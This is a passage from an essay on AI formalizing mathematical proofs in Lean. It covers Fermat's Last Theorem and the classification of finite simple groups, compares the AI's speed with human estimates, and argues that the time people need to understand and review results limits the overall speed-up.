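AI has also translated existing proofs into Lean, which mathematicians call formalization. The theorems were already proved, so this work does not add to the count of solved problems, but it is easier to estimate how long people would have needed to do it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the formalization took 11 days with limited human guidance. People had expected it to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a human-led project in 2024 with five years of funding, a period about 166 times as long as Claude took. The first goal of that project was only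 to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, whereas Claude formalized the whole proof.

The following month the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

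An early part of the same proof provides a human comparison. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in about 255 pages that every finite simple group, apart from the simplest kind, has an even number of elements. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years formalizing that theorem and finished in 2012. At the same number of pages per year, formalizing the entire classification would have taken about 350 years.

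People would surely have needed less time than that estimate. Gonthier's team spent much of its time building a library of basic algebra that later projects could reuse, and a larger team with the tools of 2026 would have worked faster. But even at ten times the speed, people would have needed 35 years to do what was done in 24 days.

Formalization gives greater certainty, and in this case it found errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more significant. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They avoided the problem by taking another route. The classification was true all along, so a 350-year figure would greatly overstate how much mathematics advanced in those 24 days.

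### Why mathematics sped up first

Pure mathematics needs no laboratory experiments, so an AI system needs only computing time to find a proof. Developing the drugs in Amodei's "compressed 21st century" also requires waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. An AI system can also work on thousands of mathematical problems at once, as OpenAI's model did, without competing for samples or equipment. In terms of Amdahl's law, AI can speed up nearly all the work of finding a proof.

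Machine checking removes another delay, because Lean can usually check a proof without anyone having to read it. Agents can therefore discard many bad attempts and build on the one that works. They can also divide a long proof among themselves, because each agent can rely on steps from other agents that have passed the check. In biology, by contrast, a mistake in an early experiment might go unnoticed for months.

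Lean checks only what the code states, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, recommends further tests when AI has written the code. About 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. The company has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

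Reading a statement takes far less time than reading a proof, so mathematicians can now be sure of results that nobody has had time to understand. Calegari calls OpenAI's papers "atrociously written". In the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, mathematicians including Tasmin Chu and Peter Scholze asked Caltech to cancel an event at which participants would use AI to try to solve open research problems. They objected that companies announce results and leave other people to verify and explain them without pay or credit, and that forty hours isn't enough to understand, solve and communicate a problem in any depth.

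The signatories' doubt that AI can solve conjectures faster than people has not held up, but their point about understanding has. The time mathematicians need to understand a result limits how quickly they can use it. Suppose people used to need five years to find a proof and six months to absorb it. If AI finds the proof in a day, the whole process still takes about six months, so it is about 11 times as fast. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release takes a specialist one month to understand, understanding them all takes 31 years of work.

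Reviewing new papers takes human time as well. If AI doubled the number of papers a conference received and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get half as much human attention.

Organisers could ask authors to explain their work aloud, to test whether at least one of them understands the paper. This wouldn't help anyone understand the paper faster, and preparing a good explanation may now take longer than obtaining the proof.

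People could also leave more of the understanding to AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of them practical, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. But he acknowledges that people could instead let AI models understand and apply the ideas. Mathematics could then keep advancing as fast as the models can work, with people learning about much of it later or never.
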